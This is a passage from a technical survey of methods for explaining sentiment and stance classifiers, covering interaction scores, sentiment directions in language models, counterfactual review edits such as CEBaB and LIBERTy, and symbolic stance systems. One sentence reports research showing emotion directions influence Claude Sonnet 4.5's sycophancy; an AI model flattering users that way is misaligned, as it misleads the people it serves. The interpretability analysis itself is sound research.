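μ(L) = Σ (−1)^(|L| − |S|) · f(S), summed over every group S contained in L

For a single word, μ is just the word's score on its own. For two words, it is the score of the pair minus the two separate scores. Added together, the contributions of all groups give the score of the full sentence. The relevance of a query q is then the sum of the contributions of the groups for which q is true:

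relevance(q) = Σ η(L) · μ(L) · λ(L, q)

Here λ(L, q) is 1 if the query q is true of the group L and 0 otherwise. The user chooses the weight η(L), and the simplest choice is 1 for every group.

Take the sentence "not very good" and suppose a classifier produces the scores in the second column, where positive numbers mean positive sentiment. (The numbers are invented, but the sentence is one that Schnake and colleagues use.)

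| Words kept | Score f | Contribution μ | "not and good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −1 | false |
| very | 0 | 0 | false |
| good | 3 | 3 | false |
| not, very | −1 | 0 | false |
| not, good | −2 | −4 | true |
| very, good | 4 | 1 | false |
| not, very, good | −2 | −1 | true |

The contribution of "not" and "good" as a pair is −2 − (−1) − 3 = −4. Two groups contain both words, so the relevance of "not and good" is −4 − 1 = −5. The relevance of "good, without not" is 3 + 1 = 4, and that of "not, without good" is −1. In this example, the classifier treats "good" as strongly positive and "not" as slightly negative, and most of the negative score comes from the combination. A list with one number per word would have to divide the −5 between the two words.

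A shortcut for this query uses only four scores: the score of the full sentence, minus the score without "not", minus the score without "good", plus the score without either. That gives −2 − 4 − (−1) + 0 = −5 again. More complicated searches require the individual contributions, whose number doubles with every extra word. Schnake and colleagues therefore considered only groups of up to four words when searching for queries. They also have a version that traces the score back through the network's layers instead of removing words.

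For a BERT model fine-tuned on film-review sentences, a standard explanation of "That was not bad" gave high scores to both "not" and "bad". SymbXAI gave a high score to "not" and "bad" together but low scores to either word without the other, which shows that the prediction depended on the combination.

SymbXAI was compared with other explanation methods by removing words one at a time, in an order chosen by each method, and recording the classifier's score after each removal. One task was to make the score fall as fast as possible, and another was to keep it as high as possible. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better in the "fall" columns and higher is better in the "stay high" columns. LRP passes a prediction's score back through the network to the words, and PredDiff removes each word separately and records the change in score.

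| Method | SST, fall | SST, stay high | Movie Reviews, fall | Movie Reviews, stay high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymbXAI | −0.39 | 6.71 | −5.42 | 6.16 |
| LRP | 0.14 | 6.49 | −4.78 | 5.47 |
| PredDiff | 0.42 | 6.62 | −4.52 | 5.40 |
| Random order | 3.91 | 3.65 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

SymbXAI did best in every comparison, but it had an advantage. It chose each word after taking account of the words already removed, while the other two methods ranked all the words once at the start. The word-removal version of SymbXAI should also do well because it defines the relevance of "not X" as the classifier's score without X, which is the quantity the test measures.

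In the more informative experiment, Schnake and colleagues returned to "A but B" and searched for the queries that best matched BERT's contributions on 36 such sentences. For "Strange it is, but delightfully so", the best query was "delightfully, without 'strange it is'". Most of the best queries followed this pattern, requiring words from B (83.9%) and excluding words from A (93.5%). This suggested that BERT should do about as well given only B. On 410 sentences, its accuracy was 84.63% with the full sentence and 84.39% with B alone.

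This is a real intervention, because the researchers deleted A and ran the classifier again. But, as with NeuroLogic's rules, nearly equal accuracy doesn't show that each sentence got the same label both times. The researchers also chose sentences in which B has the same sentiment as the whole, so a classifier that labels B correctly will be right after the deletion, however it normally uses A. A stronger test would keep B, reverse the sentiment of A and count how often the label changes.

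### Sentiment as a direction inside the model

Deleting words shows which parts of a text matter, but explaining the mechanism requires describing what happens between the words and the label. The network may represent sentiment as a direction in the space of its activations, the vectors it computes for each token. To measure how far a vector points along that direction, one multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. If the network does represent sentiment this way, positive texts should give high values and negative texts low ones.

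In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for such a direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models that were small by 2023 standards. They wrote artificial reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it." The simplest of their five methods averages the activations for positive adjectives and subtracts the average for negative ones. The most elaborate, distributed alignment search, trains a direction to have the largest possible effect on the output.

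They tested the directions by running a positive and a negative text and copying only the sentiment component from one to the other. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, the altered activation is:

h′ = h − (h · d)d + (h_other · d)d

Everything in h that is unrelated to the direction stays the same. Copying along the trained direction reversed a Pythia model's output every time on template reviews and 53.5% of the time on pairs of phrases from real film reviews. On the real phrases, copying along the directions from the simpler methods reversed between 12% and 17% of the outputs, and copying along a random direction reversed 0.6%.

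The direction does affect the output, but the 53.5% figure comes from a method that selects directions for that effect. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that this method can overfit and can push activations into states that never occur normally. The lower figures are a more cautious estimate of how much a direction found by other means controls the output, and they are still far above the random control.

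They also removed the direction from every token at every layer of a larger Pythia model, using only sentences that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and it fell to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost about three-quarters of its advantage over chance. Removing random directions changed the measures by less than 1%.

Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half of the total drop. A comma has no sentiment of its own, but the model apparently uses it to store a summary of the preceding clause. In short stories about two people who love or hate parties, altering the information stored at the commas had almost the same effect as altering the phrases before them. When the researchers inserted enough irrelevant text after each preference, altering the full stops had a larger effect than altering the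 phrases. Although people would not cite punctuation as a reason for liking a film, a faithful account of the model's steps would have to include it.

### Later experiments with emotion directions

Newer studies have tried to build the direction from emotions instead of labelled sentiment. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, wrote roughly fifty short passages for each of nine categories, including joy, fear and a neutral one. He averaged a model's activations for each category and took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. It separated positive from negative film reviews fairly well, although he had used no sentiment labels to find it.

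He then removed the direction at every layer and measured accuracy on film-review sentences:

| Model | Before | After removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.96% | 82.45% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.40% | 68.58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.61% | 50.46% |

Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points. Radwan calls this causal evidence, but cautions that it concerns a direction in the activations and does not isolate a circuit. The bigger problem is that the accuracy figures come from a separate classifier rather than from the language models' own answers. Radwan trained this classifier to read sentiment from the unaltered activations, then gave it the altered ones. It would do badly without a direction it had learned to use, even if the language model never used that direction.

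His other experiment gives some reason for this worry. He added the direction to the models' activations while they generated text and checked whether the text became more positive or negative. It did in Llama and Mistral models, with correlations of up to 0.45 between the amount added and the sentiment of the text. He detected no effect in Qwen or Gemma models, even though sentiment can be read from the direction in Qwen models, which also show the largest drops in the table.

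The main test in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that the model itself gave to the answers "positive" and "negative", rather than using a separate classifier. The researchers used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, and found directions for eight emotions from short online comments that people had labelled. Earlier research had shown that similar directions affect the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including its sycophancy, but had not shown whether a model uses them to classify sentiment.

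Khan and colleagues first confirmed that a text's eight emotion scores carry information about its sentiment. A classifier trained only on those scores could tell positive tweets from negative ones with about 90% accuracy. When they then removed all eight emotion directions together, the models' accuracy on tweets fell by more than nine points, compared with less than one point when they removed a random set of directions of the same dimension.

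That comparison isn't entirely fair. Activations in real texts vary much more along some directions than others, so removing the emotion directions changes them more than removing random directions. In the smaller model, the emotion directions accounted for 4.66% of the activations' squared size and the random ones for 0.77%. The researchers therefore repeated the test, removing only enough of the emotion component to match the size of the random change. The last column shows how much more accuracy the models lost in this test than with random removal.

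| Model and texts | Loss when emotion directions are fully removed | Extra loss when changes are the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, tweets | 9.33 points | 2.39 points |
| 3B, tweets | 9.67 points | 1.10 points |
| 0.5B, film reviews | 1.50 points | 0.66 points |
| 3B, film reviews | 4.17 points | 0.57 points |

The effects on tweets remained statistically significant after a correction for making eight comparisons, but those on film reviews did not. A stricter calculation supported only the result for the smaller model on tweets. (The two columns for film reviews come from different samples, so the drop from one to the other is only a rough guide.)

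Matching the size of the change is a harsh standard, because if a model relies on a large emotion component, removing a small part of it leaves most of it in place. But the full losses may include damage that any change of that size would cause. The true contribution on tweets probably lies between the two columns.

Neither column shows that emotions themselves are the cause. The space spanned by the emotion directions contains more than half of the direction that separates positive from negative tweets, measured by squared length. Removing "joy" and "sadness" therefore also removes much of the model's general information about sentiment. Supporting the explanation "positive because the model detected joy" would require a test that separates joy from positivity in general, which this test does not do.

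Adding a direction has a similar limitation. When Khan and colleagues added a joy direction to the activations, after filtering out patterns common in neutral text, the models leaned towards "positive". Adding a sadness direction had the opposite effect. This shows that the output is sensitive to these directions, but not that ordinary texts change the output through them. Adding 10 to the toy classifier's sum would also make every review positive, even though no actual review adds 10 to the sum.

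### Editing one opinion at a time

People can recognize and change a cause in a restaurant review without opening the model. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowd workers to edit them. Each edit had a goal, such as changing the opinion of the food from positive to negative while leaving everything else as it was. The edits covered four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise), and each aspect could be positive, negative, or unknown if the review expressed no opinion on it. With the edits, the collection grew to 15,089 texts.

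Five other workers labelled every text for each aspect, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has four stars, and changing "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" lowers the rating to two.

An edited review is a counterfactual, a version of the input with one thing changed. The effect of an aspect on a classifier is the difference between its outputs for the two versions:

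effect = N(edited review) − N(original review)

N gives a probability for each star rating, so the effect is a list of five differences. Suppose N gives the original review probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20 for one to five stars, and gives the version with terrible lobster 0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The effect of the food is +0.25, +0.35, +0.10, −0.52 and −0.18. The researchers call this the individual causal concept effect because it concerns one review. Averaging it over many reviews gives the general effect of the aspect.

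The edits allow a comparison between people and a classifier, BERT fine-tuned on the original ratings. The table shows how much the overall rating rose, on average, when an aspect changed from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in people's ratings | Change in BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 stars | 1.90 stars |
| Service | 0.98 stars | 1.42 stars |
| Ambiance | 0.93 stars | 1.27 stars |
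| Noise | 0.72 stars | 0.75 stars |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of figures well aligned, and the aspects do come in the same order in both. But BERT reacted to service about 45% more strongly than people did, so "the service was bad" explains BERT's low ratings better than it would explain a person's.

### How explanation methods scored

CEBaB is mainly meant to test methods that estimate these effects without seeing the edited review. Abraham and colleagues checked whether each estimate had the same direction and size as the measured effect, and how far apart the two were overall.

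Several of the methods use the model's internal representations. TCAV finds a direction for a concept and measures how sensitive the output is to small movements along it. INLP trains simple classifiers to detect the concept, removes the directions they rely on, and repeats this until little is left to detect. CausaLM trains a new version of the model to ignore the concept. The S-Learner instead learns to predict the model's output from the aspect labels alone.

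The researchers also included a very simple baseline. To estimate the effect of changing the food to bad, it looks for a different real review with bad food and the same opinions on the other three aspects, then subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from its output for this one. No other method estimated the effects better overall. INLP tied with it on direction, and the S-Learner was the only other method to match the best result on any measure.

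This is a poor result for methods that people had been using to explain models, but the methods compared did not all receive the same information. The baseline and the S-Learner received predicted labels for all four aspects and the change to estimate. TCAV, ConceptSHAP (another method based on concept directions) and CausaLM received neither. INLP and CausaLM can also only estimate the effect of removing an opinion, not of reversing it. The poor scores show that these explanation methods do not predict how a classifier responds to these edits, but they might do so with the same information.

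*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains a second network on the edits to imitate how the classifier would respond. The edits can come from people or from other reviews with the right combination of opinions. The drawback is that each classifier needs its own second network.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) took a more direct approach and had ChatGPT write the edited reviews. The estimated effect is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and the edit. Because this is slow and expensive, they also trained a faster matching method that learns from ChatGPT's edits how to find a suitable real review. They tested both methods on five models, including two versions of Llama 2. The table gives the average error, where 0 is perfect, with one counterfactual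 or the average of ten.

| Source of the counterfactual | Error with one | Error with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trained matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| CEBaB's baseline | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new opinion | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Written counterfactuals did much better than real reviews that happened to match. Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum requirement for faithfulness, which they call order-faithfulness. If an explanation ranks food above noise, food must have the larger effect. They prove that methods based on counterfactuals always meet this requirement if the approximate counterfactuals have the right effect on average, so the proof doesn't cover systematically bad edits. A method that relies only on observed data can fail the requirement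 when a hidden factor influences both the concept and the text.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses the same kind of effect to check language models' own explanations. It compares how much each concept matters with how often the explanations mention it.

### When an edit changes more than the opinion

All these scores treat the human edit as the correct counterfactual, but people rarely change exactly one thing. In the simplified example from CEBaB, the editor improves the service by changing "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". This edit also replaces "but" with "and". If a classifier gives extra weight to whatever follows "but", part of the measured effect of service is an effect of sentence structure.

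The toy classifier shows how large such an error can be. Suppose an editor has to add a complaint about the plot to "a superb and fun film" and writes "a fun film with a thin plot". The score falls from 5 to 0. Attributing the whole drop to "thin" would put its effect at −5, but its weight is −2. The other −3 comes from removing "superb".

CEBaB has some protection against this. For 99% of the edits, a majority of the workers who checked them agreed that the aspect had the intended value. The researchers also require the two texts in a comparison to differ in the label of only one aspect. But the labels cover only four aspects. An edit could change the reviewer's view of the prices, make the review angrier or double its length without changing any of these labels. Many of the edits were also extensive. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a completely different text, the edits cluster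 around 0.28 and 0.77.

A language model can make the same mistakes. Gat and colleagues give the example of an edit meant to change only the service that also drops the praise for the decor, which would make it useless for measuring the effect of service. When they collected ChatGPT's edits to train their matching method, they ran a classifier for each aspect and discarded any edit that also changed an aspect it wasn't meant to change. Like the human labels, this check covers only the listed aspects, so it misses changes to anything else. Averaging ten counterfactuals reduces the effect of accidental differences in wording, but it can't remove a change that most of the edits share.

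Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, think CEBaB rewards methods for imitating human editors instead of for estimating causal effects. People and language models both edit by changing as few words as possible, so their edits have similar effects on a classifier. Gat and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because their best method was a small model trained on CEBaB's human edits.

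LIBERTy generates its texts from an explicit causal model. The researchers specify which concepts influence which others, and random numbers supply the remaining variation. In a dataset of job applications, for example, gender can affect education and work experience, which in turn affect the quality of the application. GPT-4o then writes the text from the values of all the concepts, a fictional author and an outline. To produce a counterfactual, the program changes the value of one concept, updates every concept that depends on it and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same author, outline and random numbers.

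On this benchmark the ranking reversed. Model-written edits had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method, which chose similar texts using a network fine-tuned on the task. The edits also put pairs of changes in the right order about half the time (0.49), while the matching method scored 0.74.

The reversal does not prove that human edits are worse references, because each benchmark seems to favour methods that obtain counterfactuals the way it does. In LIBERTy, the matching method chooses from texts generated by the same process as the benchmark's own counterfactuals, and in CEBaB, ChatGPT's edits resemble the human edits. The benchmarks may also measure different effects. A minimal edit shows how a classifier responds when only one opinion changes, whereas LIBERTy includes everything else that would have changed as a result. A user who asks whether the food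 mattered in a restaurant review probably wants to know the first effect, while one who asks whether gender mattered in a job application may want to know the second.

LIBERTy covers medical posts, job applications and interviews with nurses, so it offers no direct evidence about sentiment. Gat and colleagues built a stance dataset like CEBaB, with reference counterfactuals written by GPT-4, and they report results similar to those on restaurant reviews. But they measured one language model's edits against another's, so a low error may only mean that the two models edit similarly.

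## Can a stance be derived from explicit propositions and arguments?

A classifier can be designed to first record what a writer believes or argues, then calculate the stance from that record, so nobody has to find out afterwards which opinions moved the label. Tsetlin machines do something similar with words, but a record of beliefs can contain the kind of reason a person would give, for example that the writer opposes masks because she thinks they don't protect anyone.

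### Belief multiplied by sentiment

In 2021, Mather, Dorr and colleagues, in *A General Framework for Domain-Specialization of Stance Detection*, applied this idea to tweets about Covid-19. Their program handles a sentence such as "Wearing a mask definitely protects me" in five steps:

1. Find the predicate and its argument, here wear(mask). A parser does this together with a semantic role labeller, a program that marks who did what to whom.
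2. Look up both words in hand-checked lists to find the belief type, which records what the thing is for. "Wear" and "mask" share the type PROTECT, while "mandate" and "mask" share RESTRICT.
3. Set the belief strength, from −3 to +3. Words such as "probably" and "not" change it.
4. Set the sentiment, from −1 to +1. This is how the author would feel about the belief if it were true.
5. Multiply the two numbers to get the attitude.

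The multiplication comes from the theory of planned behaviour, which Icek Ajzen set out in 1991.

| Sentence | Belief type | Belief strength | Sentiment | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a mask definitely protects me | PROTECT | +3 | +1 | +3 |
| Wearing a mask probably protects me | PROTECT | +2.5 | +1 | +2.5 |
| Wearing a mask doesn't protect me | PROTECT | −3 | +1 | −3 |
| Wearing a mask restricts my freedom | RESTRICT | +3 | −1 | −3 |

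"Probably" counts as +2, which the program averages with the default of +3. The last two authors have the same attitude for different reasons, which the label "against" doesn't show. One would welcome protection but doesn't believe that masks provide it, and the other resents the restriction. A study showing that masks filter the virus might persuade the first but would be irrelevant to the second.

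The example from the 2017 French election, ruin(Mélenchon, economy), works the same way. Its belief type in the later system of Mather and colleagues is DESTROY. Multiplying its belief strength of +2.5 by its sentiment of −1, as in the Covid-19 system, gives a strongly negative attitude of −2.5.

Because the record is explicit, a reader can compare it with the tweet and raise objections. The tweet reports that Marine Le Pen leads in a poll and puts "could ruin economy" in quotation marks, so the claim is somebody else's. The record has no place for the person who holds the belief, and the 2021 paper leaves identifying that person to future work. The strength of +2.5 also seems too high for "could". On the system's own scale, "possible" is +1, and averaging that with +3 would give 2. Finally, −2.5 doesn't indicate whom the author is against. A reader infers that it is Mélenchon and not the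 economy, because he is the one who could ruin it.

Some of the system's rules are guesses about people. For example, it represents "I don't wear masks" as a belief of −3 that masks protect, although the writer might have a medical exemption. In that case, the explanation "I don't wear masks, therefore I don't believe in them" would accurately describe how the system chose its label but be wrong about the writer.

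### How well the records matched the tweets

Mather and colleagues scored four versions of the Covid-19 program on 50 tweets. A linguist who had not written the program decided which stances were correct, and a stance counted only if its belief type, strength and sentiment were all right. The baseline, which looked for a listed word and ignored sentiment and words like "probably", had an F-score of 34.19. Accounting for both raised the score to 62.50, and requiring the predicate and argument to share a belief type raised it to 71.11. The final version also handled vague verbs, such as "use" in "I use a mask", and reached 78.18. It found 43 of the 55 correct stances and reported 12 where there were none.

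The true share of stances found may be lower. The tweets contained 186 pairs of predicates and arguments, but the linguist reviewed only the 98 that at least one of the four versions had marked as a stance, so any stance that all four overlooked was not counted as a miss.

This test is stricter than most tests of stance classifiers because it checks the stated reason as well as the label. But it relies on one person's reading of fifty tweets, and nobody tested whether the records helped readers understand or correct the system. The French paper didn't test this either. In it, Mather and colleagues argue that propositions make the system explainable because they connect words that aren't adjacent, such as "Mélenchon" and "economy". They evaluated a different task, detecting which political topics and moral values a tweet appeals to.

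That evaluation does give some evidence that errors are easy to trace. For the sentence "Macron is center right", the system reported an appeal to moral purity because its word list contained "right". It also reported care, authority and betrayal because of "center". Anyone who sees which words triggered these values can find and delete the faulty entries.

### A tree of arguments

A newspaper article contains many statements, and some of them may concede points to the other side. Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng (2024), in *Stance Detection with Explanations*, therefore calculate an article's stance towards a claim from the stances of its parts. Their system works as follows:

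1. A discourse parser splits the text into units and arranges them in a tree, with central statements near the top and the statements that elaborate on them below.
2. A neural classifier labels each unit "pro" or "con" towards the claim and gives its confidence.
3. The system removes units that are too dissimilar to the claim, a step called pruning.
4. It looks for phrases of disagreement such as "I don't think", removes them and reverses the label of whatever they apply to.
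5. Starting from the bottom of the tree, it combines the labels into one verdict.

The worked example is a short text about the claim that capitalism is a better system than socialism. One unit is "a capitalist economy can give rise to unfair competition", which on its own counts against capitalism. But the author wrote "I don't think" before it, so the system reverses the label to "pro", with a confidence of 0.84. The unit above it in the tree, "Rather, capitalism allows a free society", is labelled "pro" with a confidence of 0.79.

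The system combines the two using Dempster's rule, from a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. The rule multiplies the weights that two pieces of evidence give to each answer, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C) / (1 − K), summed over every B and C whose overlap is A

K is the total weight of the contradictory combinations. In this example the weight left over from "pro" goes to "con", so the units give "con" 0.16 and 0.21:

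- both "pro": 0.79 × 0.84 = 0.6636
- both "con": 0.21 × 0.16 = 0.0336
- contradictory: 0.79 × 0.16 + 0.21 × 0.84 = 0.3028

The combined weight for "pro" is 0.6636 / (1 − 0.3028), or about 0.95. Two units remain. One is "pro" with a weight of 0.80, and the other, which concedes some positive things about socialism, is "con" with 0.77. Including them gives about 0.96 for "pro", though the paper's diagram has 0.95.

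The theory also allows leftover weight to stay uncommitted, to represent "don't know". The first two units would then have given 1 − 0.21 × 0.16, or about 0.97. When all the leftover weight goes to "con", the rule is equivalent to multiplying odds, here 0.79 to 0.21 times 0.84 to 0.16. Multiplying odds is reasonable if the units are independent evidence, but sentences in an article often repeat one another. If an author made the 0.79 statement twice in slightly different words, the combined confidence would rise to 0.93 without any new argument.

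### The tree's accuracy and its ratings

Saha and colleagues compared how existing neural classifiers performed on the whole article and inside the tree. In these tests the units were whole sentences, because clauses had given worse results. The table shows the F-score, averaged over "pro" and "con", for two of the classifiers, MoLE and HSD.

| Texts | MoLE alone | MoLE in the tree | HSD alone | HSD in the tree |
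|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAC (long debate texts) | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| *New York Times* opinion pieces | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fake News Challenge articles | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| ARC (short texts) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Createdebate posts | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The tree reduces accuracy only slightly on most of these datasets and sometimes improves it, although both classifiers lose four or five points on the news articles. A third classifier, MT-DNN, did slightly worse in the tree on four datasets and equally well on the opinion pieces. Dempster's rule itself contributed only modestly, scoring 0.76 in one comparison, against 0.74 for averaging confidences and 0.73 for a majority vote.

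Saha and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate explanations of the opinion pieces from 1 to 5. For the longest articles, the pruned tree scored 3.50 for informativeness and 3.60 for overall quality, while the better of two automatic summarizers scored 2.84 and 2.82. The pruned tree also scored higher on shorter articles, by smaller margins. The unpruned tree scored lower than that summarizer on short articles in everything except avoiding repetition.

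These ratings measure plausibility. The workers saw the claim, the correct label and the extracted sentences, and judged how well the sentences justified the label. They never saw the article, so they couldn't tell if all three systems had missed its main argument. The survey also included only articles that the tree had labelled correctly, so it didn't test the tree's explanations of wrong labels.

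The workers didn't see the whole calculation either. To keep the survey short, the researchers showed at most ten sentences, chosen for being near the top of the tree or having a combined confidence of at least 0.95. This selection can leave out the sentences that decided the label. For example, one article rejected the claim that anti-white bias is a problem, and the system correctly labelled it "con". But the explanation used only sentences from the first part of the article, which concedes points to the claim, and omitted the arguments that made the article "con" overall. The workers preferred this explanation to those of the summarizers but still rated it very low. The full tree is guaranteed to explain the label because the system computes the label from it. To find out whether the selected sentences give the same label, someone would have to rerun the calculation on those sentences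 alone.

### Logic written by a language model

A language model can translate text into symbols itself, without word lists or discourse parsers. In the general method of *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates a question into a program, in a language such as Python, and an ordinary interpreter runs the program to get the answer. For a stance, the program might contain two facts, that the writer believes masks don't protect people and that the writer wants protection, and a rule for deriving "against masks" from them. Anyone can rerun the program, or change one fact and see whether the answer changes.

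The guarantee covers only the second stage. A language model could choose "against" because of a hostile tone and then write facts that lead to that label. The interpreter would correctly derive "against" from those facts, but they would be a rationalisation of the model's choice. In an extreme case, the program could be a single line that sets the answer to "against". Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage remains opaque.

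For stance, Song and colleagues' method, FOLAR, prompts a language model to reason step by step and write rules in first-order logic, which adds variables and expressions such as "for every author" to predicates with arguments. The rules then go into a Logic Tensor Network, which, unlike an ordinary solver, allows statements to be partly true. Suppose a rule applies when the author thinks a policy is harmful and cares about the people harmed, and the network assigns these conditions truth values of 0.9 and 0.8. One common way of computing "and" is to multiply the values, so the rule applies to degree 0.72. A reader can check that multiplication, but the two values being multiplied usually come from trained neural components.

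*Induce, Align, Predict* (2025) objects that logic-based stance methods typically write new rules for each text, which makes it hard for them to transfer what they learn to a new topic. Writing new rules each time also weakens them as explanations, because a rule written for one tweet only has to fit that tweet. If a rule must also work for other tweets, it can fail on them, so its successes are better evidence that it describes how the system classifies. The paper proposes turning whole chains of logical reasoning into patterns that can be reused across topics.

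### Deciding from propositions alone

A classifier given both a text and a set of propositions may rely only on the text. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by withholding the text from the classifier. Its task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to stance detection, which can be framed as deciding whether a tweet implies that its author supports a policy.

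In the paper's example, the system must decide whether "The children are outdoors" follows from a sentence about two girls playing soccer in a park. One language model splits the sentences into atomic propositions, such as "The girls are in a park". A second model converts these into triplets, each with one of 28 permitted relations, such as "play AtLocation park". The system adds general knowledge from the ConceptNet database, including "girl IsA child" and "park AtLocation outdoors". A third language model, with 0.8 billion parameters, receives only the resulting twelve triplets and outputs the answer.

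The table compares this system with the same 0.8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the original texts. SNLI consists of image captions. For ANLI, people wrote examples in three rounds to fool strong models.

| Test | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from triplets |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 70.4% | 56.5% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 57.2% | 46.2% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.3% | 46.3% |

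On captions, the loss is about the same size as the variation between training runs. On the harder texts, it is between 9 and 14 points, and about 600,000 extra training examples barely reduced it. Boufouss and colleagues conclude that the triplets leave out information the task needs. For example, "since 1953" and "in 1953" become identical.

Other losses would be worse for stance detection. None of the 28 relations can place one proposition inside another, so the system loses the nesting in "X believes that Y" and "X may Y". It could represent the tweet "The mayor believes masks are useless" much like "Masks are useless", even if the writer is quoting the mayor to mock him. Mather and colleagues' notation at least records how strongly someone holds a belief, but not who holds it.

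Splitting the text can also change its meaning. Pommeret, Gerald and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Atomic Propositions Help Weak Extractors*, measure the information in a statement by the share of possible situations in which it is true:

I(φ) = −log₂(situations in which φ is true / all situations)

Splitting "A and B" into separate propositions never asserts more than the author did, but splitting "A or B" does. A and B can be true or false in four combinations. If these are equally likely, "A and B" carries 2 bits because it is true in only one of them, while A alone is true in two and carries 1 bit. "A or B" is true in three and carries only about 0.4 bits, so extracting A from it adds information. For example, splitting "Either the minister lied or her staff misled her" would make the author appear to have made two accusations.

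Pommeret and colleagues trained their splitting model with this principle in mind but checked only some of its output by hand. In a test of identifying relations between named things across texts in six languages, splitting the texts first raised a small model's accuracy from 30.8% to 38.9%. But it lowered a stronger model's accuracy from 75.7% to 65.5%, partly because the split texts had lost about 17% of the names.

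Boufouss and colleagues say an auditor can trace a wrong prediction to a specific line by checking whether each proposition follows from its sentence, whether each triplet follows from its proposition, and whether the added knowledge supports the conclusion. But the third language model can also draw a wrong conclusion from correct lines, in which case there is no line to correct.

The list shows what information the model received, which may differ from what it used. In the soccer example, Boufouss and colleagues say that the conclusion depends on "girl IsA child" and "park AtLocation outdoors", since the other triplets never connect girls with children. Yet accuracy on SNLI was 89.5% without any of the added knowledge and 89.2% with it. The model had probably learned in its original training that girls are children and parks are outdoors, so it may have answered the soccer example correctly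 without using those two triplets. Deleting them and running the model again would show whether it needed them for that example. Boufouss and colleagues plan a similar test in which people would try to repair wrong predictions by editing the triplets.

### The step from text to symbols

All these systems have a part that people can inspect and a part that they can't, and the division falls in different places.

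| System | How it gets symbols from the text | How it gets the label from the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional analysis | Neural role labeller and hand-checked word lists | Multiplication |
| Stance tree | Trained discourse parser and neural stance classifier | Dempster's rule |
| Faithful Chain-of-Thought | Language model | Ordinary program |
| FOLAR | Language model | Logic with degrees of truth |
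| Graphs of propositions | Two language models | A third language model |

Anyone can repeat a multiplication or an application of Dempster's rule and get the same label. But the stance tree's calculation starts from numbers such as 0.79, and nobody can say why the neural classifier gave a sentence 0.79 instead of 0.60. In effect, the tree replaces one unexplained judgement about an article with a dozen unexplained judgements about its sentences. This is still an improvement, because a person can check a judgement more easily when it concerns one sentence than when it concerns a whole article.

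The same applies to propositions. A reader can decide whether a tweet claims that masks don't work without knowing how the role labeller produced that reading. But checking records one at a time can miss biases. Suppose a language model tends to interpret ambiguous tweets as hostile when the author's name sounds foreign. Each record might look defensible, and the symbols would contain no trace of the name. To detect the pattern, someone would have to change only the names and compare the records before and after.

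A more basic problem arises when the structure doesn't produce the label. Suppose a company labels articles with a neural classifier and displays a stance tree next to each label. The tree explains the text by listing the arguments for and against the claim and what they add up to, but it doesn't explain the classifier, which never used it. The tree and the classifier can also disagree. On the news articles, MoLE scored 0.78 alone and 0.73 in the tree, so the two must have labeled some articles differently. Even when they agree, the classifier may have relied on something that isn't in the tree.

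### A rule-based model beside a neural one

Systematically comparing a neural classifier with a separate symbolic model can still reveal something about the classifier. *Explainable Subjective Stance Classification with SetFit in Political Discourse* (Reyes, 2026) compared two such models on 1,280 sentences, mostly by American presidents and vice presidents, that each supported or opposed a political issue. The neural model was SetFit, which fine-tunes a transformer on a small number of examples. The rule-based symbolic model checked each sentence for eight kinds of words, including "pro" words like "foster" and "con" words like "fight", and added up the learned weights of the kinds it found.

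On 200 test sentences, SetFit was right 99.5% of the time and the rule-based model 81%. Reyes excluded sentences with an ambiguous stance, so both models would probably do worse on ordinary political speech. SetFit made one mistake and the rule-based model made 38. Since there were only two possible labels, the models agreed on either 161 or 163 sentences. The rules therefore can't account for SetFit's label in nearly one sentence out of five.

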